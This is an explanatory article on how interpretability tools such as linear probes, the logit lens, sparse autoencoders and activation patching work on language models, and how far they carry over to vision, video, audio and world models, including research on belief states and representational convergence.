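# Interpreting the internal states of vision, video, audio and world models

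## How internal states are analysed in text models, and what the methods rely on

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what the results of these calculations represent and how they lead to the output. These results are numbers that make up the network's internal state, and the vector computed at one place for one input is called an activation. The network learns how to compute these numbers during training, but training doesn't label what they represent. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled program into code that people can read.

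Researchers refined most current interpretability tools on language models, whose inputs and outputs are both words. Many systems now take in pictures, video or sound, or predict what will happen when a robot moves its arm. The tools carry over only partly to these systems, because several tools rely on convenient properties of text.

### The basic tools

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another, while components called MLPs work on each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream:

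hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here h is the running vector and F is what layer l contributes. If h is (1, 0) and the layer contributes (0.5, 2), the next layer receives (1.5, 2), so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues conclude from this that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. They also conclude that single coordinates have no special status, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. Such a purely additive stream is unusual, and even ResNets, a common family of image networks, apply non-linear functions to theirs.

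A linear probe checks whether an activation contains a chosen property in a simple form. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term. The researcher records activations for many labelled inputs and fits

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the predicted probability that the property is present. For example, one could record layer 10 on a thousand sentences, half of them in the past tense, fit w and b on 800, and count the correct predictions on the other 200. The model itself stays as it was. A high score means that the information is there, which is less than showing that the model uses it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeat a warning from earlier work that probes can rely on features unrelated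 to the model's performance.

The logit lens needs no labelled data. As its last step, a language model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one column for each entry in the vocabulary. This gives every entry a raw score, or logit, and the highest score marks the most likely next word. The lens applies the same step early, to an activation from the middle of the model:

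logits = LayerNorm(h) · W_U

The logit lens takes an activation h from partway through the model and applies the final LayerNorm, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and then the output layer, which scores possible next words. If an activation halfway up the model, at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in", gives "Paris" the highest score, the answer is already present at that depth. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It in effect sets the contributions of all remaining layers to zero, and this does not always work, even on text. Belrose and colleagues show an example with GPT-Neo-2.7B in which nothing interpretable appears before layer 21. With two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-scoring word in more than half the layers was often the word that had just been fed in. Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies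 a learned correction A·h + b for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. It consistently gave better predictions than the logit lens.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from neither a chosen property nor a vocabulary. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It computes a list of strengths f = σ(Wₑx + b), where σ now stands for a function that sets most of them to zero, and rebuilds the activation as W_d·f. Training minimises

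‖x − W_d·f‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. For example, an activation on the word "Paris" might be reconstructed as 3 × "French city" plus 1.5 × "place name", with a small error. Someone names each direction, or feature, afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. Early work in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* extracted many interpretable features from a single-layer language model. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 12 and 74 features are active per token in GPT-2 Small.

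Testing whether a model depends on an activation requires changing it. Ablation sets the activation to zero (h ← 0) or to its average over a dataset (h ← h̄). For example, given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a researcher might zero one attention head's output and measure how much the score for "Mary" falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. They also warn that ablation can understate a component's contribution, because other components can compensate for its removal. In one set of experiments, they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation showed only about 30% of it.

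Steering adds a vector v to the activation h, giving h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength. For example, v could be the average activation on formal letters minus the average on casual messages. Adding it at one layer should make the model's replies more formal. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* notes that such vectors require well-annotated data, and that SAE directions can be used without it.

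Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. It takes two prompts, a clean one ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and a corrupted one ("The Colosseum is in"), and three runs. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt and notes the output, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one activation overwritten by its saved clean version. The effect is a fraction:

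recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. Recovery is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), so patching this one activation restores two thirds of the lost score. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, prefer to measure the difference between two logits, here "Paris" minus "Rome", as do Heimersheim and Nanda. The difference cancels the effect of any component that raises the logits of all city names equally.

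In activation patching, copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run finds components that are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction finds components that are necessary to keep it. If the answer requires components A and B together, restoring A alone does not bring the answer back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A alone brings the answer back, and corrupting A alone does not break it.

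The method of corruption also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They either replaced the landmark's name with another or added random noise to its vector. Noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16. The peak almost vanished when they replaced the name, and across settings it was two to five times lower. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use, though they call their evidence tentative. The advice to replace words rather than add noise is easy to follow for text.

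### Models of images, video, sound and environments

*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) points out that probing, patching and sparse autoencoders all consist of reading an activation, possibly overwriting it, and observing an effect. None of these steps requires text, but models differ in where their activations are located and what effects can be observed.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each much as a language model treats a token. Many, including CLIP and DINO, add an extra position, the CLS token, which gathers a summary of the whole image. CLIP learns by matching images to captions, while DINO learns from images alone. A vision-language model (VLM) passes the vectors for an image's patches into a language model as visual tokens and produces text, such as the answer to a question about a photograph. A video encoder works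 on blocks that each cover an area of the image across several frames. ViViT is trained on labelled clips and V-JEPA on unlabelled ones.

A speech encoder, such as the one in OpenAI's transcription model Whisper, converts a recording into a sequence of vectors, each covering a small fraction of a second. A diffusion model, often guided by a text prompt, starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture or clip remains. Its internal state therefore varies across steps as well as layers.

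A world model predicts how an environment will change, often given an action. In Challagundla and colleagues' scheme, an encoder compresses each observation into a code zₜ, and a transition function computes the next state, sₜ₊₁ = τ(sₜ, zₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is the action, if there is one. Applying the model repeatedly to its own predictions produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states. Designs vary considerably. The Dreamer models carry a recurrent memory from step to step, IRIS predicts discrete codes with a transformer, and I-JEPA predicts in a learned vector space and has no decoder to turn its state back into a picture.

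A robot policy maps camera images, and often a written instruction, to movements, whereas a world model makes predictions. Some systems, such as Dreamer, contain both, but a world model doesn't need a policy.

### What text supplies free of charge

A language model's unembedding matrix can translate any activation into the model's vocabulary, though the translation may be poor. This vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 and more than 250,000 in BLOOM. Vision transformers are seldom trained to predict the next word, and Joseph and colleagues note that image patches lack a canonical dictionary. Researchers therefore have to borrow a vocabulary, for instance from the captions that CLIP places in the same space as its images.

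Text also comes in units that people already recognise, whereas an image patch is a fixed-size square that may contain half a wheel and some road. Each patch can contain a lot, because one common version of CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches. GPT-2, by comparison, handles up to 1,024 tokens.

The methods also rely on people reading examples. Someone naming an SAE feature can skim twenty snippets of text in a minute and see the word they share. Pictures are as quick to look at but more ambiguous. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues in the online journal Distill, describes a neuron in an image classifier that appeared to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied examples suggested that it responded to the texture of the fur, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Sound takes longer to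 review because a person has to play each excerpt.

Patching relies on pairs of inputs that differ by one word, so these pairs are perhaps the hardest feature of text to do without. Replacing a tower in a photograph changes thousands of pixels, and usually the shadows and skyline too. Adding noise or painting a grey square is much easier, but it may disrupt the model's internal mechanisms by giving it unfamiliar inputs, as Zhang and Nanda suspected noise does in text models.

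| Text | Images | Video | Sound | World models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Captions in a shared image-text space; the word list of an attached language model | Captions; names of actions; measured motion | Speech sounds, transcripts, names of noises | Physical quantities such as position and speed; decoded pictures, if the model has a decoder |
| Discrete units | Patches | Blocks spanning several frames | Short slices of time | Time steps; learned codes in some models |
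| Examples readable at a glance | Images with the responsive region marked | Short clips | Audio excerpts, with a plot of pitch over time | Decoded frames or plots of a rollout |
| Pairs differing by one word | One photograph with a single object edited | Simulated clips that differ in one movement | One sentence with a single word re-recorded | One starting state with a single variable or action changed |

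World models do well in the last row because, where a simulator of the environment exists, it can restart from exactly the same state with one action changed. This gives a cleaner comparison than most edited photographs allow.

### Image classifiers came first

Interpretability largely began with vision models and later spread to language models. Alain and Bengio, for example, fitted linear probes to two image classifiers, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, and found that the probes separated the classes steadily better at deeper layers.

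Feature visualisation is older still. The researcher starts from an image of random noise, computes how each pixel affects a chosen neuron, and adjusts the pixels repeatedly until the neuron responds strongly. *Feature Visualization* traces the core idea to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. The method suits images because pixel values, unlike words, vary continuously. Without constraints, it produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron but means nothing to a person, so much of the later research was on ways to keep the images natural.

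Olah and colleagues applied it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. A companion post, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), explains that the network's early layers detect edges, and later ones build these up into textures, patterns, parts and finally objects. Some neurons responded to a mix of things, including one that responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah and colleagues' article suggested that single neurons may therefore be the wrong unit to study, and that combinations of neurons, or directions, may be an alternative. Sparse autoencoders are a later method for addressing the same problem.

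The Distill Circuits thread, a series of articles begun in 2020, was an attempt to reverse engineer the vision model InceptionV1 by working out how its neurons connect. A year later, Elhage, Olah and colleagues studied transformers. They named the thread as their predecessor and knew of no comparable project for language models, but they found that transformers needed a rather different approach. Interpretability research on language models then overtook research on vision models. Joseph and colleagues attribute the lag in vision partly to missing software and a shortage of pretrained weights.

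### Why it matters for safety

Developers and users keep discovering new abilities in large models, some of them harmful, even years after training. Elhage and colleagues gave this as a reason for studying language models from the inside. Language models at least produce text that people can inspect, including the answer and, in many recent models, a written chain of reasoning, though it may be incomplete. Vision, audio and action models give no written account of most of what they compute. For example, a video encoder outputs vectors, and a robot policy outputs movements.

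Suppose an automated car brakes late for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The car's world model may have stopped tracking the pedestrian while the van blocked the view, or it may have kept tracking the pedestrian's position but the policy gave it too little weight. These faults need different repairs, but both can produce the same late braking, so an engineer has to examine the internal state to tell them apart.

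## From word tokens to a general notion of internal state

To interpret a model without a vocabulary, researchers need something other than word tokens to look for. Language models are a good place to find an alternative, because they also hold information that doesn't correspond to any token.

### Text models hold more than words

Text can depict the same object with different tokens. ASCII art draws with keyboard characters, and SVG is a code format that lists an image's shapes and their coordinates. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku smiley faces in both formats, after removing any comments that named the parts. They found an SAE feature that was active on the eyes of both faces and on prose about eyes in several languages. An eye was the character "@" in the ASCII face and a line of code for a small circle in the SVG face, so the feature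 can't depend on a particular token. They found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats, in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The features' responses depend heavily on the surrounding drawing. The eye feature responded to an "@" only after the top of a head, and to the small SVG circle only after a larger one that could serve as a face. When the researchers moved the eyes above the face in the file, the feature stopped responding, because a language model reads in order and nothing before the eyes suggested a face. When they moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes in a drawing of a dog, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. The features seem to track what a shape probably represents in the picture, given the text so far.

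Tarng and colleagues also changed what the model drew. When they asked the base version of Sonnet 4.5 for a smiley-style face and steered against a "say smile" feature, it drew a frown. Steering at about half that strength produced a straight mouth. They describe the work as preliminary and haven't traced how these features become active. Here too, "cross-modal" means several formats of text, since the model was given no pixels.

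A language model also keeps track of quantities that the text never mentions, such as how many characters it has used on the current line. To predict a line break in text wrapped to a fixed width, a model must count these characters, compare the count with the usual line length, and check whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

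A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) The researchers also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, so the model does not store the count along one direction, even though a linear probe predicts it well. Six directions captured 95% of the curve's variation. A relative of the sparse autoencoder split the same curve into ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, with about two active at a time.

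The curve has two advantages over a straight line. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions on a straight line requires very large numbers or very small gaps. A single number also makes comparison hard, because attention heads compare vectors by multiplying them. A count of 40 with a width of 50 gives 2,000, and so does a count of 50 with a width of 40, although the first line of text has room left and the second has overrun. With a curve, a head can rotate the counts so that each lines up with a slightly larger width, and the product peaks when the line of text is nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that do this with different offsets, which together give a finer estimate of the space remaining.

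They confirmed that the model uses the curve. Zeroing the six directions that contain it worsened the model's predictions most where the next token was a line break. In one prompt where the true count was 42, they replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. Making this change in only the six directions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

The researchers first tried probing and patching directly but made little progress, because their probes targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the token's position and the line width. They found the right quantities through the learned features. In a video or robot model, where it is even harder to know what to look for, a probe may also fail because it targets the wrong quantity.

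### Defining the state by what it predicts

The eye feature and the character count both carry information from earlier text that helps to predict later text. This suggests defining the state, for any sequence, as whatever about the past helps to predict the future. More precisely, two pasts lead to the same state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on predicting chaotic systems, makes this idea exact.

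The state of a frictionless pendulum is its position and velocity, and how it reached that state makes no difference to its later motion. A single photograph doesn't show the velocity, so *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) gives its world model's encoder three successive frames.

The past often leaves several possibilities open, in which case the best available state is a list of probabilities. The standard example is a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols. An observer sees only the symbols. The observer's probabilities for the hidden states are called the belief state, though the term does not imply conscious belief.

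Let ηᵢ be the probability that the process is now in hidden state i. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ᵢⱼ be the probability that a process in state i emits symbol x and moves to state j. The probability of seeing x and ending in j is then the sum of ηᵢT⁽ˣ⁾ᵢⱼ over all i. Adding these up over every j gives the total probability of seeing x. Bayes' rule divides the first quantity by the second:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is a row of probabilities and **1** is a column of ones, which does the adding up.

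Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a symbol, then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, and otherwise emits "0". An observer initially assigns each state probability 0.5, then sees a "1". The probability of being in A and emitting "1" was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for B it was 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability of A rises to 0.4 / 0.55 = 0.727. Since the process may then switch, the probability of A at the next step is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The table continues the calculation, showing each belief after accounting for a possible switch.

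| Symbols seen | Probability of A | Probability that the next symbol is "1" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| 1, 1 | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| 1, 0 | 0.404 | 0.502 |
| 0, 1 | 0.505 | 0.553 |

The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order but give different beliefs, so counting the 1s is not enough to determine the belief. In the two right-hand columns, the chance of a "1" is always 0.3 plus half the probability of A. A linear probe that finds either quantity will therefore find the other, and it can't show which of them the model represents.

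Other processes separate the two. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses one that cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who has seen no bits considers 0 and 1 equally likely to come next, and so does one who has just seen "10". If a 0 follows, the observer who saw "10" knows that the next bit is a 1, while the other gives a 1 a probability of only two thirds. A model trained to predict one bit at a time could merge these two states without making its next prediction worse, but the prediction after that would be worse. Training on the next symbol therefore rewards a model for keeping information about the more distant future.

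### Belief states inside transformers

To test whether transformers hold belief states, Shai and colleagues trained a small one on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners, and the beliefs an ideal observer can reach in Mess3 form a fractal. For every input, they calculated the ideal belief b, recorded the activation a, and fitted b ≈ Wa + c by linear regression. A two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional residual stream contained the predicted fractal.

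The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it held when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which beliefs were paired with which activations, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. This rules out the possibility that the regression was flexible enough to produce the fractal from any set of activations.

In Mess3, as in the two-state example, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities determine each other. To test which of the two a transformer represents, the researchers trained one on a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) far better than they matched distances between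 next-bit predictions (0.31). The test somewhat favors beliefs, because the representations came from a regression fitted to beliefs. The regression recovered the whole belief state only from all the layers together, so a researcher who records one layer can miss it.

These systems were very small, with three to five hidden states, and the researchers changed no activations, so they could not tell whether the transformers used the belief states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed both limitations in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six ordinary open language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. The models had to infer each process from the prompt alone. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled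 beliefs scored extremely low.

The team then overwrote the belief in the activations at the last ten positions. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the model's predictions shifted to match the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. When they steered at earlier layers, later layers tended to restore the original belief. For most combinations of model and process, a tuned lens trained on the true probabilities predicted better from intermediate layers than the model did in its final output, so the activations held useful information that was missing from the output. However, Balcells and colleagues selected processes with low randomness and distinctive belief patterns, and they concede that the effect on predictions may come only from the part of the belief that determines the next symbol.

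A high probe score also proves little until someone runs the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained transformers on two interacting processes and reports that probes for both beliefs scored at least 0.83 before any training and at least 0.998 after 50,000 steps. The untrained network probably scores so well because it passes on much of the recent input, and recent symbols largely determine the belief.

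Sparse autoencoders can mislead in a different way. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns of "tiling", in which several features cover different ranges of one variable. These features can form a shape like a belief triangle even when the model isn't representing several possibilities. The ten character-count features tile a curve this way. A triangle of features is therefore only a candidate belief representation until other tests support it.

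The exact belief update processes symbols one at a time, but attention processes all earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in transformers trained on Mess3 approximates the belief. It starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with less weight on older ones. In the two-state example, one "1" raises the probability of A by 0.182, and this effect is multiplied by 0.8 at every later step. For two 1s the corrections give 0.827, but the true value is 0.781. For four 1s the sum exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability. In the Mess3 transformers, attention likewise produced an incorrect fractal, which the following MLP corrected. Activations recorded between attention and the MLP would therefore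 show a regular pattern that is not yet the belief state.

Realistic scenes contain many things that change at once, and a belief about every combination would soon become too large to store. Five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so a full belief takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take two each, or ten in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers learn separate beliefs and place them in subspaces at right angles to one another, even when the residual stream has room for the joint belief. If video models do the same, a researcher could study one object's state without first working out the states of all the others.

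### The same state in different coordinates

A model can hold the right state and still have no number inside it that means "position" or "velocity". Let s be the true state of the environment. A camera turns it into an image, and an encoder turns the image into the model's own state z, so the two steps together amount to a function:

z = r(s)

If r is invertible, s can be recovered from z, so no information is lost. The model can also predict perfectly in its own coordinates. When the environment moves from s to f(s), the model can use the rule z′ = r(f(r⁻¹(z))), which describes the same motion. We therefore can't tell from good predictions which r the model learned. A property is identifiable if the data and the training method determine it, and here they determine s only up to an invertible change of coordinates.

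Take a ball with position p and velocity v that moves by v at each step, and suppose that the model stores two mixtures of them:

z₁ = p + v
z₂ = p − v

In matrix form, r multiplies (p, v) by the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). A ball at position 3 with velocity 1 has z = (4, 2). One step later it is at position 4, and z = (5, 3). The model can compute the new z directly from the old one, without separating position from velocity, using the rule z₁′ = 1.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ and z₂′ = 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂.

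Suppose a researcher studies z₁ alone. It equals 4 for this ball, but also for a ball at rest at position 4. Ablating z₁ by setting it to 0 gives z = (0, 2), which describes a ball at position 1 moving backwards. To raise the velocity by 1 without changing the position, the researcher has to change both coordinates by adding (1, −1). A linear probe can easily recover the position from both coordinates, because it is half of z₁ plus half of z₂.

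The map r can also be curved. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the character count, a single number, along a curve in six dimensions. Adding a fixed vector to a point on a curve usually moves it off the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which studied language models on numerical tasks, concludes that straight directions are often an inadequate description and that interventions need to follow the curvature.

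Extra information can narrow down r. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick, 2026) keeps a diffusion model fixed and trains a small additional map on its activations, using information such as time or control inputs. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, each coordinate of the map's output matches one true variable, though the order and scale are unknown. One condition is that the extra information changes how the variables behave in enough different ways. If the conditions hold only roughly, the coordinates may still be mixtures of the true variables. A robot's recorded motor commands are a natural source of such information, while unlabelled clips provide much less.

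A rough practical check is to compare separate training runs. Schmidt and colleagues measured how well the best linear map plus a shift could turn one run's states into another's. Averaged over three simulated control tasks, the match was 43.4% for DreamerV3, 87.5% for TD-MPC2 (another world model), and over 95% for their own model. A direction found in one DreamerV3 run may therefore have no close counterpart in another. A model whose runs agree can still perform poorly. LeWM, which predicts in a learned vector space, reached 99.5% but earned only 5 of 1,000 possible points on the pendulum-balancing task.

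### The claim that all models converge

Since coordinates are arbitrary, researchers often compare two models by looking at which inputs lie close together in each. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this approach to argue that networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow and train on more data and tasks. This would apply even to networks trained on different modalities, because photographs and captions record the same world. If they are right, tools and labels developed for language models should carry over to vision and sound fairly easily.

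Their measure starts from a set of photographs with captions. For each photograph, they find the k most similar photographs according to a vision model, and for its caption, the k most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common, so with k = 10 and three shared neighbours it is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more closely. On captioned images from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models.

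Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a representation must serve, the fewer representations are suitable, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. They acknowledge that some information exists in only one modality. Touch, for instance, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size inflates many similarity scores. On measures that compare all the data at once, unrelated representations score higher when their vectors have more dimensions relative to the number of samples. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two 30-layer models, that is the highest of 900 scores, which can be high by chance.

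The correction shuffles the pairs, so that photographs go with the wrong captions, and measures how high the score gets by chance. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the global measures. Agreement remained about which inputs are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. The paper proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

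*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on even this weaker version. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, so the ten nearest neighbours made up about 1% of the collection. With so few candidates, two models may pick the same car photograph because there is no closer match. In a collection of millions, the vision model might instead find a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car.

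When the researchers expanded the collection to 15 million pairs, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 after the same expansion, so the larger collection can't explain the drop by itself. The score was stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. Images and text thus share broad categories, and the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is also at this coarse level. Tests on video and audio with 100,000 items showed the same pattern.

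Koepke and colleagues tested whether short captions, which omit most of what a picture shows, explain the weak agreement between vision and language models. They generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Even then, across the full set of distances between images, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between vision models. The original trend linking agreement to language ability also weakened. Recent language models no longer followed it on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, although it partly continued on two older benchmarks.

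A low neighbour score doesn't prove that two models hold different information. Stretching one coordinate of a model's state tenfold may give every input new neighbours, yet dividing that coordinate by ten recovers the original state. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single linear map from a vision model to a language model let the language model caption images and answer questions about them. Such a map shows that one model can use the other's information, but not that the two arrange it alike.

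*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but argues that representations can't converge to the proposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events in the world, because that distribution isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older philosophical problem. If an activation appears for horses and also for cows seen in the dark, correlation can't settle whether it represents "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow". It recommends examining what the activation does in a task, which is close to what ablation and patching already do.

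Models of the same modality agree strongly with each other, and separately trained vision and language models share broad categories. This is some evidence of convergence, but it does not support the stronger claim that these models are approaching one representation. A word such as "car" is therefore a reasonable first guess at a label for a vision model's state, but a more specific label such as "car facing left" needs a direct test on images that differ only in the direction the car faces.

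## Choosing and recording the states to analyse

To test a label such as "car facing left", a researcher first records the model's activations. Most researchers can't store all the activations for a whole dataset, so they have to decide which ones to keep, and every way of reducing the data hides some of what the model computed.

### Units and their sizes

In a vision transformer, the usual unit is the patch. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches of P by P pixels, has

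N = HW / P²

positions. A square image of 336 pixels in 14-pixel patches therefore has 24 × 24 = 576. A traffic light that fills a quarter of a patch shares one vector with the sky around it.

A video encoder typically uses blocks of 16 by 16 pixels that span two frames. A clip of 64 frames at 256 by 256 pixels then has 32 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 blocks. Comparing blocks can't show which of two events came first if both happen within the same pair of frames. Whisper turns 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds. It pads shorter recordings with silence, so five seconds of speech fill only the first 250 positions, and an average over all 1,500 comes mostly from padding.

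The table gives the storage needed for one input at two bytes per number. It assumes 24 layers of width 1,024, the size of the middle model in Meta's family of image and video encoders (*Perception Encoder*, Bolya and colleagues, 2025).

| Input | Positions | One layer | All 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 336 × 336 pixels | 576 | 1.2 MB | 28 MB |
| Sound, 30 seconds | 1,500 | 3.1 MB | 74 MB |
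| Video, 64 frames | 8,192 | 16.8 MB | 403 MB |

These figures cover only the residual stream after each layer. Attention weights take up much more space because every position has a weight for every other position. For the video clip, storing them for 16 heads in each of 24 layers would add about 52 GB.

The states from a thousand such clips take up 403 GB even without the attention weights, so researchers usually keep a few layers, a random sample of positions, or an average over positions. Random sampling suits sparse autoencoders, which process each vector separately, but it easily misses small objects. If an object covers four patches and the researcher keeps a random 5% of all patches, the chance of missing the object completely is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

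In most image, video and speech encoders, attention connects all positions, so the vector at one position can hold information from anywhere in the input. The vector for a block in frame 10 may reflect something that happened in frame 30. To find out what the model can infer by frame 10, the researcher should give it only the first ten frames.

A recurrent memory doesn't have this problem, because it has received only past observations. In Challagundla and colleagues' scheme, the state at each step consists of the memory sₜ and the code zₜ for the current observation. sₜ does not yet include the latest observation, while zₜ alone may omit an object that is out of view. Recording both takes little storage, since a memory of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kB per step.

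### What averaging removes

Averaging over positions reduces the 403 MB clip to 49 kB, but it removes most information about location. A feature that is active on only one of 576 patches has 1/576 of its strength in the average, and the average is the same whichever patch the feature was active on.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained linear probes on the average patch vector of DINOv2. The probes predicted an image's mean colour with an R² of 0.735, but R² was only 0.038 for the broad variation in colour across the image, such as a blue top and a green bottom.

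Keeping every patch can also make a probe less accurate. A probe on the full sequence of patches predicted mean colour with an R² of only 0.573, although the average is a simple function of those patches. The full sequence gives the probe hundreds of times as many inputs, so the probe probably needs many more training images to find the right combination.

Averaging frame vectors over time removes information about their order. *Perception Encoder* represents a clip by the average of eight frame vectors, so a clip of a door opening gets the same representation as the same eight frames in reverse, which show the door closing. Its largest model still classified actions better than several video models that process frames jointly. A high score on action classification is therefore weak evidence that a model's state contains the order of events.

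### Patches that the model uses as memory

A few positions can dominate an average or a map. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, measured the norm, or length, of each output vector in the largest DINOv2 model. Most were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150, and these outliers were roughly ten times as long as the others. At a rate of 2%, an image of 576 patches has about 12 outliers, which together can weigh as much in an average as 120 ordinary positions.

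The outliers appear around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single vectors to find out what information they contain. The table shows the accuracy of some of these probes.

| Property predicted | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
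| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm patches lose much of their local information and hold information about the whole image instead. Darcet and colleagues propose that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them as working memory.

This reuse misleads researchers who map where information lies. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to identify the type of aircraft, applies it to every patch, and colours the patches where it succeeds. The map may highlight empty sky because the model has copied information about the aircraft there. Attention maps from the CLS token are misleading in the same way, because the token attends strongly to these reused patches.

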